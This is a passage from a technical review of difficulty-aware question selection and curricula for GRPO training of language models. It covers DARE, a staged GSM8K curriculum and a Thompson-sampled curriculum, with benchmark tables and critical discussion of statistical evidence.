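To turn estimates into a batch, DARE draws questions with probability proportional to a symmetric Beta density,

P(q) ∝ [d̂(1 − d̂)]^(κ/2)

which peaks at a difficulty of 0.5 and falls away equally on both sides. At κ = 2 this is LILO's p(1 − p), used as a sampling weight, and a larger κ makes the peak narrower. Zhou and colleagues prefer the rule to a hard cut-off because easy and hard questions keep some chance of selection, which should limit forgetting and keep exposing the policy to hard material.

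With the paper's setting of κ = 100, though, that chance is tiny. Compared with a question at an estimated difficulty of 0.5, one at 0.375 has 4% of the weight, one at 0.3 has about one 6,000th, and one at 0.8 has about one five-billionth. Questions at exactly 0 or 1 have zero weight. Unless there are too few medium questions, the rule behaves almost like the cut-off it replaces.

### Selection alone: faster, but hardly better

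Zhou and colleagues then trained with each estimator choosing questions of medium difficulty, and changed nothing else in the objective. The error column below shows how far, on average, the true pass rates of the questions each method picked as medium were from 0.5, measured on 200 held-out questions.

| Way of choosing | Error | Final accuracy on MATH-500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
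| Random selection | 0.37 | 67.4% | 627 |
| Last failure rate | 0.30 | 67.9% | 625 |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 69.0% | 649 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.28 | 69.4% | 650 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.28 | 69.7% | 635 |
| Self-judgement | 0.37 | 69.8% | 626 |
| DARE's estimator | 0.19 | 69.8% | 632 |
| Fresh rollouts | 0.17 | – | – |

DARE's difficulty estimates come close to fresh measurements. The threshold of 3 in its check was the best of five that Zhou and colleagues tried on these same 200 questions, so the reported error is slightly optimistic. But even the worst of the five gave an error of 0.25, lower than that of every rival method.

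The better estimates did little for final accuracy. The best and worst results differ by 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500, and self-judgement tied for first even though its picks were no closer to the target than random ones. Answers did not get shorter either, which is unsurprising because choosing different questions doesn't reward the policy for writing less.

Selection did speed up training. In a related comparison, where most of the competing methods used their original training recipes, uniform sampling took 118 steps to reach 67% on MATH-500, Bayesian updating 92, embedding similarity 64 and the DARE run 42.

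In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) found the same pattern on other models. Their sampler fills up to three quarters of each batch with questions that the policy recently solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first and then levelled off. In two of three comparisons, the baseline ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher. They attribute this gap to reusing questions too aggressively.

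They also give a reason to distrust tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model in Zhou and colleagues' study. When they trained it on the same 32 questions at every step, it did as well as or better than when they trained it on all 13,000. If the choice of questions affects this model so little, comparing selection methods on it may miss real differences or show gains that do not carry over.

Zhu and colleagues report larger gains from selection alone. With eight rollouts per question and the same total of 296,000 rollouts, their sampler beat uniform sampling by 2.6 points on Qwen3-0.6B, 3.8 on Qwen3-4B and 11.4 on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The runs stopped there, so they do not show whether uniform sampling would have caught up with more training.

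### Easy, medium and hard questions

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a trainer should also change how the policy learns from each question. DARE sorts the questions in a batch by estimated difficulty:

- **Easy, below 0.3.** The policy makes four attempts with a lower length limit, and correct answers lose a little reward for length. The trainer also lets the probability of good answers rise further in one update than usual.
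- **Medium, from 0.3 to 0.8.** Training follows ordinary GRPO with eight attempts.
- **Hard, above 0.8.** The policy makes 16 attempts. If the buffer holds an earlier success, eight of them come with a hint, an outline taken from that success. Wrong answers earn a small bonus for length, to discourage the policy from giving up early.

The length adjustments are at most 0.0001, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, they have almost no effect. In a group where every answer is correct, they are the only difference between rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, if the trainer keeps it, scales them up to the size of ordinary advantages. Suppose the model gives four correct answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens to a question with an estimated difficulty of 0. Their rewards differ only in the fifth decimal place, but their advantages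 are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, so the group trains the model to write shorter answers.

In the same way, a group of 16 wrong answers trains the policy to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text helps. Doubling the bonus made answers to OlympiadBench problems 40% longer and lowered accuracy by a point. The extra attempts are better justified, because at a pass rate of 0.02, going from eight attempts to 16 nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, to 28%.

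### What the full method achieved

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE raised MATH-500 accuracy from 67.4% to 72.6%, about twice the best gain from selection alone. It also beat every rival method on four other maths tests. On GSM8K, it scored 84.5%, against 77.6% for GRPO and 82.9% for Bayesian updating. On 83 AIME and AMC competition problems, it scored 50.6%, against 45.8% for GRPO, a difference of four problems.

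DARE shortened answers on MATH-500 only slightly, to an average of 601 tokens instead of 627. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels, length and accuracy hardly changed. On the hardest level, answers were 12% longer and accuracy rose from 45.5% to 53.6%, the largest gain of any level. So DARE gained more from letting the policy write longer answers to hard questions than from shortening answers to easy ones.

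The length penalty shortened answers when Zhou and colleagues used it without the bonus for hard questions. GSM8K answers shrank from 370 tokens to 233 and accuracy rose six points, but accuracy fell one to two points on OlympiadBench and Minerva, a test of multi-step quantitative problems.

Zhou and colleagues added each part of DARE separately to plain GRPO, which averaged 45.2% over five benchmarks. The estimator added 1.8 points, dynamic selection 3.1, the easy-question penalty 3.3 and the hard-question bonus 3.5. Together they added 5.6 points, about half the sum of the separate gains. The parts' effects therefore overlap a good deal, although Zhou and colleagues describe the parts as complementary.

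The same ablation on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model shows a gain of 10 points, but its baseline looks wrong. The GRPO scores in its table match the smaller model's scores on every benchmark the two tables share, including 66.8% on MATH-500. Elsewhere in the paper, the larger model reaches 75% on that test with uniform sampling.

The speed-up on the larger model also needs careful interpretation, because it reflects when each accuracy curve happened to cross one threshold. DARE reached 75% on MATH-500 in 14 steps, while uniform sampling took 122, nearly nine times as many. But averaged over the whole run, accuracy was 73.2% with DARE and 72.2% with uniform sampling. Embedding similarity did as well as DARE, at 73.3%.

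Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 46.9% with DARE and 45.0% with GRPO on the HumanEval coding benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it scored 71.4% with DARE and 69.3% with GRPO. The best competing method came within a point of DARE on both.

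## How hard the training questions should become: a staged curriculum on GSM8K

LILO and DARE both target questions that the policy solves about half the time throughout training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether the target should move towards harder questions as the policy improves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and first measured how much the difficulty of individual problems changes during an ordinary training run.

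### Difficulty during one run

They tracked 1,495 problems, a fifth of the training set, during one pass of standard GRPO over all 7,473. At the start and at 13 later checkpoints, the current policy attempted each tracked problem 32 times.

The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%, while the ranking of problems from easiest to hardest changed slowly. The rank correlation between the first and last measurements was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the medium band, with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, ended up with mostly different problems. It started with 270 problems and ended with 160, of which only 56 were in the original group.

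Rank correlation is computed over the whole range of pass rates, while a band covers only a narrow part of it. If training raised the pass rate of every problem near the middle by 0.2, a problem at 0.5 would move to 0.7 and leave the band, but the order would stay the same. So an old list of medium problems soon becomes mostly wrong, even though an old easy-to-hard ordering is still fairly accurate.

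Some of the turnover is sampling noise. If a problem's pass rate stays at 0.5, two sets of 32 attempts at it still differ by 0.10 on average, which is enough to move about a third of the problems out of the band. After 100 steps, 41% had left, so noise could account for most of the early turnover. By step 500, 70% had left, and by the end 79%, far more than noise can produce.

The evidence that problems get easier and then harder again is weaker. With a threshold of 0.125 for counting a move, 53% of problems reversed direction at least once. With a threshold of 0.25, only 5% did. For a medium problem, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.125 from chance alone, so many of the reversals are probably noise.

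### Four conditions and a gate

Li and colleagues then compared four ways of training:

- **Standard GRPO** passes once over the whole training set and takes no account of difficulty.
- **The fixed order** ranks all problems by the untrained policy's pass rate over 32 attempts, then trains from easiest to hardest without measuring again.
- **The fixed medium band** trains only on problems that the current policy solves three to five times in eight.
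- **The staged curriculum** moves through five bands, each harder than the last.

The last two use a gate. The policy attempts each problem eight times, and the problem enters the loss only if the number of correct attempts is inside the active band. The trainer doesn't use the rollouts for any other problem.

| Band | Pass rate | Passes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.625–0.875 | 5–7 |
| B2 | 0.5–0.75 | 4–6 |
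| B3 (medium) | 0.375–0.625 | 3–5 |
| B4 | 0.25–0.5 | 2–4 |
| B5 | 0.125–0.375 | 1–3 |

No band admits zero or eight passes, so every admitted group contains both passes and failures. Sampling noise blurs the bands, however. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 lands in B5 36% of the time through an unlucky draw.

The staged curriculum holds out 128 problems from each band to decide when to move to the next. After every 50 updates, the policy attempts the held-out problems from the current band. If two checks in a row fail to beat the best score by more than 1.07 points, the trainer returns to the best checkpoint and starts the next band from there. The margin is based on the spread of scores from ten evaluations of one unchanged model.

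### One band harder, then one too many

The untrained model solved 61.4% of the GSM8K test set. All four conditions improved on this.

| Condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, best score | 64.59% | 64.14% | 64.59% | 64.44% |
| Fixed order, best score | 65.35% | 64.97% | 65.35% | 65.22% |
| Fixed medium band, best score | 64.59% | 64.22% | 64.67% | 64.49% |
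| Staged, selected B4 checkpoint | 65.58% | 65.35% | 66.79% | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 updates in B5 | 63.53% | 64.04% | 64.58% | 64.05% |

Training that stayed at medium difficulty reached the same peak as training that ignored difficulty. Moving on to B4 added 1.4 points, and continuing to B5 lost 1.9 points.

The fixed order did well despite its stale estimates. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an estimated pass rate of 40% based on the untrained policy's scores, but the current policy solved them 56% of the time. At step 6,500, when the hardest problems came next, the estimate was 14% and the current policy's pass rate was 15%, so training on easier problems had barely helped with them.

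In one respect the comparison favours the baselines. Each baseline is scored at whichever checkpoint did best on the test set, while the staged curriculum is scored at the one checkpoint chosen using held-out problems. But the staged runs also differ from the others in several ways at once, including a training pool that is 640 problems smaller, so Li and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of complete procedures.

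*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, estimates that if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of five points, showing a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per condition and showing a two-point gain takes about 99. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the ratio of spread to gain. GSM8K scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.8 points here. With those spreads, showing the lead over the fixed medium band takes about three seeds, and showing the 0.7-point lead over the fixed order takes about eleven. But a spread estimated from three runs is unreliable, and if the true spread is twice as large, both seed counts quadruple. The gain over medium difficulty is therefore plausible for this small model on this dataset, but the gain over a plain easy-to-hard order is unproven.

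The claim that B5 is too hard is doubtful for a different reason. Test accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points in all three runs after the switch, but it also swung that much in the fixed-medium runs, where the band never changed. In one of those runs, accuracy dropped within 50 updates from 64.2% to 61.4%, the untrained model's score.

Two of the staged runs were also already declining in B4. In the 100 updates after the selected checkpoint, accuracy on the B4 held-out problems fell by 9 points in the first run and 12 in the third. In B5, the corresponding falls on B5 problems were 7 and 5 points. Only the second run was stable in B4 and declined in B5. The declines may have come from harder problems or from any further training past the peak.

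### A schedule that adjusts itself

The staged curriculum never returns to easier problems, but *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) used a schedule that can. The model was trained on Countdown, where it combines two to five given numbers to reach a target. Every 100 steps, the trainer tests the policy on 100 held-out problems of each size. The schedule moves to larger problems sooner if the policy is ahead of plan and slows down if it is behind. If accuracy on the smaller problems falls below its earlier best, the schedule spreads training over more sizes.

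Over four seeds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 42.4% with this adaptive schedule, 35.0% with a fixed easy-to-hard schedule and 26.4% with plain GRPO. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on every seed, by between 1.3 and 17 points. Plain GRPO collapsed to 7.7% on two seeds and scored above 43% on the other two. Because the results varied so much, Pant and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

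On the seed with the largest gain, the adaptive schedule trained more on five-number problems and less on three-number ones than the fixed schedule did, but accuracy on three-number problems still rose. This is one run, but it suggests that practice on harder problems can improve accuracy on easier ones, which would also help explain the gain from B4 on GSM8K.

### What hard questions change inside the model

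In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard questions from the MATH training set, using the same number of rollouts for each. A question was easy if a model passed all eight attempts at it, hard if it passed none, and medium otherwise. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
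| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9% | 37.6% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1% | 46.7% | 43.0% | 47.6% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 19.7% |

For every model, medium questions gave the best results of the three sets and hard questions the worst. But medium questions beat the full dataset by less than a point, and another of the study's tables lists a different average for the full-data run on the smallest model, 36.7%. The difference between the two tables is twice that model's lead. "Medium" also covers one to seven passes, which includes all five GSM8K bands, so these results don't conflict with moving from B3 to B4.

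Hard questions did poorly partly because they tend to produce zero-variance groups. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) calls such questions discovery-limited.

But some hard questions lowered accuracy once the policy learned to answer them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one question at a time, repeated throughout the run. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.0% before training. It ended between 65.0% and 68.6% for the ten easy questions and between 64.6% and 72.0% for the ten medium ones. Three of the ten hard questions never produced enough successes to learn from, and for the other seven, accuracy ended between 48.0% and 71.4%. One harmful question in the study asks for the cost of two weeks of pills, but its answer key gives the cost of one day.

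The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The words that activate a feature often show what it responds to. The researchers scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to words typical of reasoning than to other words, then tracked the scores through training.

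Training on medium questions strengthened the largest number of reasoning features and weakened few. In the single-question runs, one of the strengthened features responds to words such as "substituting" and "simplifying", which name steps in a solution. Easy questions strengthened a feature that responds to the equals sign just before a numerical result, and answers became shorter. Hard questions weakened the largest number of reasoning features. The features they strengthened included one for "therefore" and "so" and another for "is", words that appear in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is sound.

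This is a plausible account of how a model could learn to write longer solutions without solving more problems. The evidence is still mostly correlational, since the features are labeled by the words that activate them. Training on hard questions also produced 35 new features that did not appear with the other two sets, compared with five unique to easy questions and four unique to medium ones, but the researchers attribute most of these to chance.

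### Making the hardest questions usable

The same researchers made hard questions easier by replacing a number in the question with an unknown z, supplying the original answer and asking for z. Models trained on these versions scored five or six points higher on average than models trained on the originals.

The method can create errors, as one of the study's own examples shows. In the original question, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, a + 1/b and b + 1/a are the roots of x² − px + q = 0, and the goal is to find q, which is 9/2. The reversed version replaces the 2 with z, gives q = 9/2, and lists 2 as the correct value of z. But q = z + 2 + 1/z, so z = 1/2 is also correct, and a verifier that accepts only 2 would reject it.

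Another option is to use help from a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the policy attempt each question 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 questions near that limit, then ran GRPO on a range of questions that included some the policy had never solved. They did this three times.

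Across five models, the method raised the share of test questions solved at least once in 256 tries by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The method changes both the worked solutions and the choice of questions, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. But it suggests that the limit seen on GSM8K depends on what help the policy gets and isn't a fixed level of difficulty.

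### Replacing mastered questions

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a dynamic difficulty curriculum that raises difficulty one question at a time. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, attempts each science question eight times. The curriculum drops the questions it always solves, starts with those it solves six or seven times, and saves the rest for later.

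In each epoch, the trainer records how often the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solves each question in the active set. A question counts as mastered if its pass rate is above 0.9, so with eight rollouts, all eight must be correct. At the end of the epoch, the trainer replaces each mastered question with one from the easiest remaining group.

The evaluation used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, and GPQA-General, the same questions rewritten without the choices.

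| Training questions | Questions per epoch | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100,000 | 50.3% | 18.7% |
| Easiest questions removed | 100,000 | 52.4% | 19.2% |
| Hard questions only | 100,000 | 51.7% | 17.4% |
| Curriculum, pool of 100,000 | 13,100 | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| Curriculum, pool of 461,000 | 82,400 | 54.2% | 20.6% |

The smaller curriculum roughly matched uniform sampling with 87% fewer questions per epoch, scoring 1.6 points higher on one test and 0.4 lower on the other. Simply removing the easiest questions scored slightly higher than the smaller curriculum on both tests, so the curriculum's benefit was less training per epoch rather than better accuracy. The larger curriculum scored best, but it used 4.6 times as many different questions as the baselines, which could account for the gain.

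A different model sets the order in which questions enter, and that order is never updated, much like the fixed order on GSM8K. Only the decision to retire a question depends on the current policy, and it uses rollouts that training needs anyway. The rule never retires a question that the policy can't master. A question with a wrong answer key therefore stays in training and takes eight rollouts in every epoch, unless the policy learns to give that wrong answer.

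## Choosing questions before generating answers: the Thompson-sampled curriculum

LILO, DAPO's filter and the gate in the staged GSM8K curriculum all measure a question's difficulty by generating answers to it, then discard the answers they can't use. Koyluoglu's *Thompson-sampled curriculum* (TSC) instead predicts which questions will produce a mix of right and wrong answers before the policy generates any, and then uses every rollout in the update.

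### How much generation goes to waste

The untrained Qwen3-1.7B attempted each of 37,970 maths questions eight times. It never solved 34.3% of them and solved 17.1% every time, so uniform sampling wastes about half of its generation on this pool.

Adding rollouts per question reduces the share of zero-variance groups only slowly, because most of these groups come from questions that the model almost never or almost always solves. During training with uniform sampling, 62% of groups had zero variance with four rollouts per question, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32, so each doubling reduced the share by about a fifth.

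The share of groups whose rollouts all get the same score varies a lot with the task. It was 68% on a pool of Python problems, and about three quarters of that 68% were problems the model always solved. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) measured 39% for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which one rollout can take 30 actions. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the share was about 80% late in the run. It was 1.1% for an agent that writes financial research reports, because its judge gives partial credit and two reports seldom get exactly the same score.

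Zero-variance groups also shrink the gradient when the loss is averaged over every rollout in the batch, including those with zero advantage, as trainers commonly do. If half the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is half as long as it would be without those rollouts. Zhai and Wang stopped groups early when their rollouts had begun with nearly the same actions. The zero-advantage share of the batch fell from about 40% to 28%, and the gradient became 1.16 times as long. Removing zero-variance groups so acts partly like raising the learning rate, which complicates any comparison between samplers.

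### Nine bins and a belief about each

Several existing samplers choose questions before generating answers, but they keep a separate score for each question. The method of Zheng and colleagues, for example, is more likely to skip a question the more times in a row its group has had zero variance. It cut total training time by up to half without losing accuracy. Such a score improves only when the question comes up again, and in Koyluoglu's 250-step runs the average question comes up between 0.03 and 0.21 times.

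TSC instead sorts questions into nine bins by how many of the untrained model's eight attempts were correct, from zero to eight. It keeps one estimate per bin, so each new group informs the estimate for every question in its bin.

The estimated quantity is the *reward spread*, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. For k passes among G rollouts,

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

and Koyluoglu's identity ties it to the total size of the group's advantages:

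Σ|A_i| = 2√(G(G − 1)) × σ

A sampler that favors a large spread therefore selects the groups that contribute most to a GRPO update. Since the spread is the square root of p(1 − p), TSC favors the same questions as LILO.

For each bin, TSC holds a belief about the spread in the form of a normal distribution. Every belief starts with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. A training step then runs as follows:

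1. TSC draws one random number from each of the nine beliefs, picks the bin with the largest number and takes a question from that bin at random. It repeats this until the batch is full.
2. The policy generates G rollouts per question, the verifier scores them, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.
3. TSC moves the belief of each sampled bin towards the spread that its groups produced.
4. The variance of every other bin grows by 0.00001, up to a ceiling of 0.01.

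Thompson sampling draws a random value for each bin from the current beliefs about its spread, then favors bins with high values. A bin with an uncertain estimate is therefore sometimes chosen again, while a bin with a well-measured low spread rarely is.

Suppose TSC samples a bin for the first time and half the rollouts pass, so the observed spread is 0.5. The update first adds the growth term to the variance, then computes a gain g, which sets how far the belief moves:

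v′ = 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.01001

g = 0.01001 / (0.01001 + 0.0356) ≈ 0.2195

new mean = 0.3 + 0.2195 × (0.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.344

new variance = (1 − 0.2195) × 0.01001 ≈ 0.0078

The 0.0356 is the observation noise, which Koyluoglu measured as the variance among groups from the same bin. Because one group is noisy evidence, the mean moves only about a fifth of the way to 0.5. For a bin that TSC samples often, the gain settles near 0.017, so each new group moves the estimate less than 2% of the way toward that group's result.

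Step 4 includes a growth term because a bin that gives no signal now may give some later. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) kept such questions in the pool while training Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions by searching. About 20% of the pool's distinct questions went from zero variance to a mixed group during the run. But TSC's growth term is slow, adding at most 0.0025 to a bin's variance over 250 steps, a quarter of the starting value. In 500-step runs, the never-solved and always-solved bins held 51% of the pool but received 0.3% of the draws.

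TSC took 89% of its draws from the bins with three, four or five passes, which hold 18% of the pool. Within that range, it shifted towards harder questions as the policy improved. The five-pass bin's share of draws fell from 19% in the first 100 steps to 8% in the last 100, while the three-pass bin's share rose from 22% to 35%. This shift was milder than the move to harder bands that Li, Chen and Lu programmed by hand on GSM8K.

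Questions never change bins during the maths runs. The questions in the medium band changed quickly on GSM8K, so the bins probably become mixed in difficulty as training proceeds. Consistent with this, TSC's share of zero-variance groups rose from 10.7% in the first 250 steps of a 1,000-step run to 14.2% in the last 250.

### Ten batch shapes, 168 runs

A budget of 64 rollouts per step can go to four questions with 16 rollouts each, or to 16 questions with four each. Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling at ten combinations of question count and rollouts per question. For each combination and sampler, Koyluoglu tried at least three learning rates, widening the range until the best rate had a worse one on either side. Every setting ran for 250 steps with two seeds, for 168 runs in all. The runs trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model.

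The score is the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each of 500 held-out questions. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Questions × rollouts per step | Uniform | TSC | Gain in points | Zero-variance groups removed | Variety within a step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 | 55% | 0.97 |
| 8 × 4 | 39.84% | 40.77% | +0.93 | 57% | 1.24 |
| 4 × 8 | 40.70% | 40.49% | −0.21 | 83% | 1.08 |
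| 16 × 4 | 40.48% | 41.12% | +0.64 | 55% | 1.32 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 | 77% | 1.40 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 | 88% | 1.08 |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 | 57% | 1.51 |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | +0.87 | 80% | 1.36 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | +0.80 | 85% | 1.46 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 | 96% | 1.18 |

TSC was ahead in seven of the ten shapes, by 0.64 points on average, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Its best score was 42.9%, a gain of 5.4 points from training, against 41.6% and a gain of 4.1 points for uniform sampling. The paper's headline claim that TSC increases the gain from training by 32% comes from the ratio of these two gains.

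At the smallest budget, 4,000 rollouts in total, TSC scored 1.36 points below uniform sampling. Its average gain rose with the number of rollouts per step, reaching 1.17 points at 128. Uniform sampling needs fewer rollouts to reach a modest target. It reached 40.5% with 4,000, while TSC needed 8,000.

A single row of the table is weak evidence. Koyluoglu estimates that one run's score has a standard deviation of 0.80 points, so two equally good methods could differ by up to 1.56 points in a single row. Only the gains at 8 × 8 and 32 × 4 are larger than that. On MATH-500, the gain in those two shapes was about one point, half as large as on the held-out set, and the 8 × 8 lead had disappeared by step 500.

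TSC kept its lead on the held-out set, unlike Baroian and Berger's replay sampler, which started faster but finished lower. Averaged over steps 600 to 1,000, TSC scored 41.9% against 40.5% at 8 × 8, and 42.2% against 41.2% at 32 × 4.

### How learning rate and batch shape change the winner

TSC's measured advantage over uniform sampling depends on the learning rate, so a comparison at a single rate could have been misleading. Across the shapes where both samplers had a run at the same rate, TSC's average gain was 0.26 points at 0.00001 and 1.31 points at 0.00002. Changing the learning rate can also shift one sampler's score by more than any gain in the table. At 4 × 4, uniform sampling scored 40.95% at the lower rate and 36.89% at the higher one, and the latter is worse than the score without training.

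Fatemi advised lowering the learning rate for prioritised sampling because the updates are larger. TSC's groups did have 1.7 to 2.0 times the total advantage of uniform sampling's groups. Yet TSC's best learning rate was eight times higher than uniform sampling's at 8 × 8, and half as high at 4 × 32. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends scaling the learning rate with the square root of the total batch size, but that rule gives both samplers the same rate, and their best rates differed in four of the ten shapes.

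The two samplers also do best with different batch shapes. At 128 rollouts per step, uniform sampling went from 40.9% with 32 questions to 41.6% with four, because it can reduce the number of zero-variance groups only by making groups larger. TSC already picks questions that tend to give mixed groups, so it needs only four rollouts each and did best with 32 questions. Which sampler looks better therefore depends on the shape tested. Uniform sampling was slightly better at 4 × 16, while TSC was two points better at 32 × 4. Even uniform sampling has no standard shape to use as a baseline, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that small groups are best at low compute budgets and large groups at high ones.

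The size of TSC's lead also depends on the rank of the adapter. Koyluoglu repeated the 8 × 8 comparison with a LoRA adapter of twice the rank. Uniform sampling again scored 40.2%, but TSC dropped from 42.25% to 40.68%, so its lead shrank from 2.01 points to 0.48. TSC was still ahead at all five learning rates, so the direction of the result seems fairly robust.

### Filters, fixed weights, SPaCe and DAPO

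Koyluoglu compared TSC with four other selection methods at 8 × 8, again tuning the learning rate for each:

- Offline filtering removes the questions that the untrained model solved zero or eight times, and samples uniformly from the remaining 18,454.
- Fixed weights use TSC's bins without ever updating them. Never-solved and always-solved questions get no weight, and among the rest the harder bins get more.
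- DAPO's filter discards zero-variance groups after generation and refills the batch.
- The scheduler from SPaCe applies Thompson sampling to clusters of questions and prefers clusters with a low pass rate.

*SPaCe* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) clusters questions by meaning and difficulty, draws each whole batch from one cluster, and lowers the score of any cluster that stops improving. Koyluoglu tested this scheduler and TSC on the same 21 clusters, built from seven topics and three levels of difficulty.

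| Method | Questions grouped by | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups in the update | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | – | 40.24% | 46% | 64 |
| Offline filtering | Solve count | 41.22% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights | Solve count | 41.57% | 19% | 64 |
| TSC | Solve count | 42.25% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | – | 42.51% | 0% | 137 |
| TSC | Topic and difficulty | 41.01% | 23% | 64 |
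| SPaCe scheduler | Topic and difficulty | 40.65% | 54% | 64 |

DAPO and TSC tied on accuracy, but DAPO generated 34,280 rollouts in 250 steps, compared with 16,000 for TSC. A DAPO run took 7.8 hours, and a TSC run took under five hours. On Qwen3-4B, with one seed each, they tied again (57.5% for DAPO and 57.6% for TSC), and DAPO generated 2.28 times as many rollouts.

TSC's advantage over the two static methods is less certain. They achieved half to two thirds of its gain and trailed it by 1.03 and 0.68 points, both within the 1.56-point noise range. So the experiment doesn't establish that updating the beliefs during training beats choosing the questions once. Using 8 × 8 also makes every selector's gain over uniform sampling look larger, because uniform sampling had its second-worst score there. At 4 × 16, with the same 64 rollouts per step, uniform sampling reached 41.64%, slightly above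 both static methods.

Like the Kimi rule, SPaCe favors questions with low pass rates, and it has the same weakness. The untrained model never solved 54% of the questions that SPaCe served. Accuracy was still close to TSC's on the same clusters. This tested only SPaCe's selection rule, because Koyluoglu ran it on the full pool, while Do and colleagues designed the method to train on at most 100 examples. In Do and colleagues' own experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, SPaCe scored 78.2% on MATH-500, GRPO with 10,000 questions scored 71.6%, and the untrained model scored 75.4%. More than half of SPaCe's lead over GRPO therefore comes from GRPO having made the model worse.

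*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), by a separate team, also tests selection before generation. In each step, before any answers are generated, a small trained network predicts which eight of 24 candidate questions the policy will solve about half the time. This improved results on two of six models, and both gains held up with new seeds. Picking eight of the 24 at random gave no gain, so the benefit comes from the choice of questions. DAPO's filter did worse when each method used the same number of tokens.

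### Paying for the bins

TSC generates no extra rollouts during training, but building its bins takes eight attempts at each of the 37,970 questions. That makes 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as a whole 8 × 8 run. DAPO generates about 18,000 extra rollouts per run, so **TSC generates fewer rollouts in total than DAPO only after about 17 runs on the same pool**. Koyluoglu treats the pass as one-time work shared by all later runs, which is fair for a research group tuning many settings but less so for someone training one model. Offline filtering and the fixed weights need the same pass.

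Difficulty labels that take less compute to produce might be good enough. The labels that come with the dataset were measured on a stronger model and are a poor substitute, since they identify only about a third of the questions that give this model zero-variance groups. But the labels don't need to be precise. When Koyluoglu measured 500 questions again with 16 attempts each, 34% of them moved to a different bin, but the ranking of the bins by spread barely changed. *ThinkPrior* (2026) aims to estimate a question's difficulty at the start of training without any rollouts.

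Another way to reduce computation is to make a few attempts at each question in the batch, then use the remaining rollouts on questions with mixed results. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* does this with an asymmetric band of success rates. It keeps hard questions with a rare success, which are becoming useful, and drops nearly solved ones sooner. Koyluoglu reports that the method reached a target accuracy with 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer rollouts than DAPO. That saving is at least as large as TSC's, and the method needs no first pass over the pool. However, Koyluoglu did not run TSC, so this is not a direct comparison.

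### Code and a research agent

On Python problems, where a program earns a reward only if it passes every unit test, the same model started at 66.1%. After 32,000 rollouts at 8 × 8, it scored 71.9% with TSC and 70.6% with uniform sampling. TSC reached uniform sampling's best score with 63% of the rollouts. On other benchmarks, the differences were within the spread between seeds. In the two shapes that Koyluoglu tried, TSC was ahead by 1.0 and 0.4 points on HumanEval+ and behind by 1.5 and 0.6 on MBPP+. HumanEval+ gives the signature of the function to write, as the training problems do, but MBPP+ doesn't, so TSC may have fitted the training format more closely than uniform sampling did.

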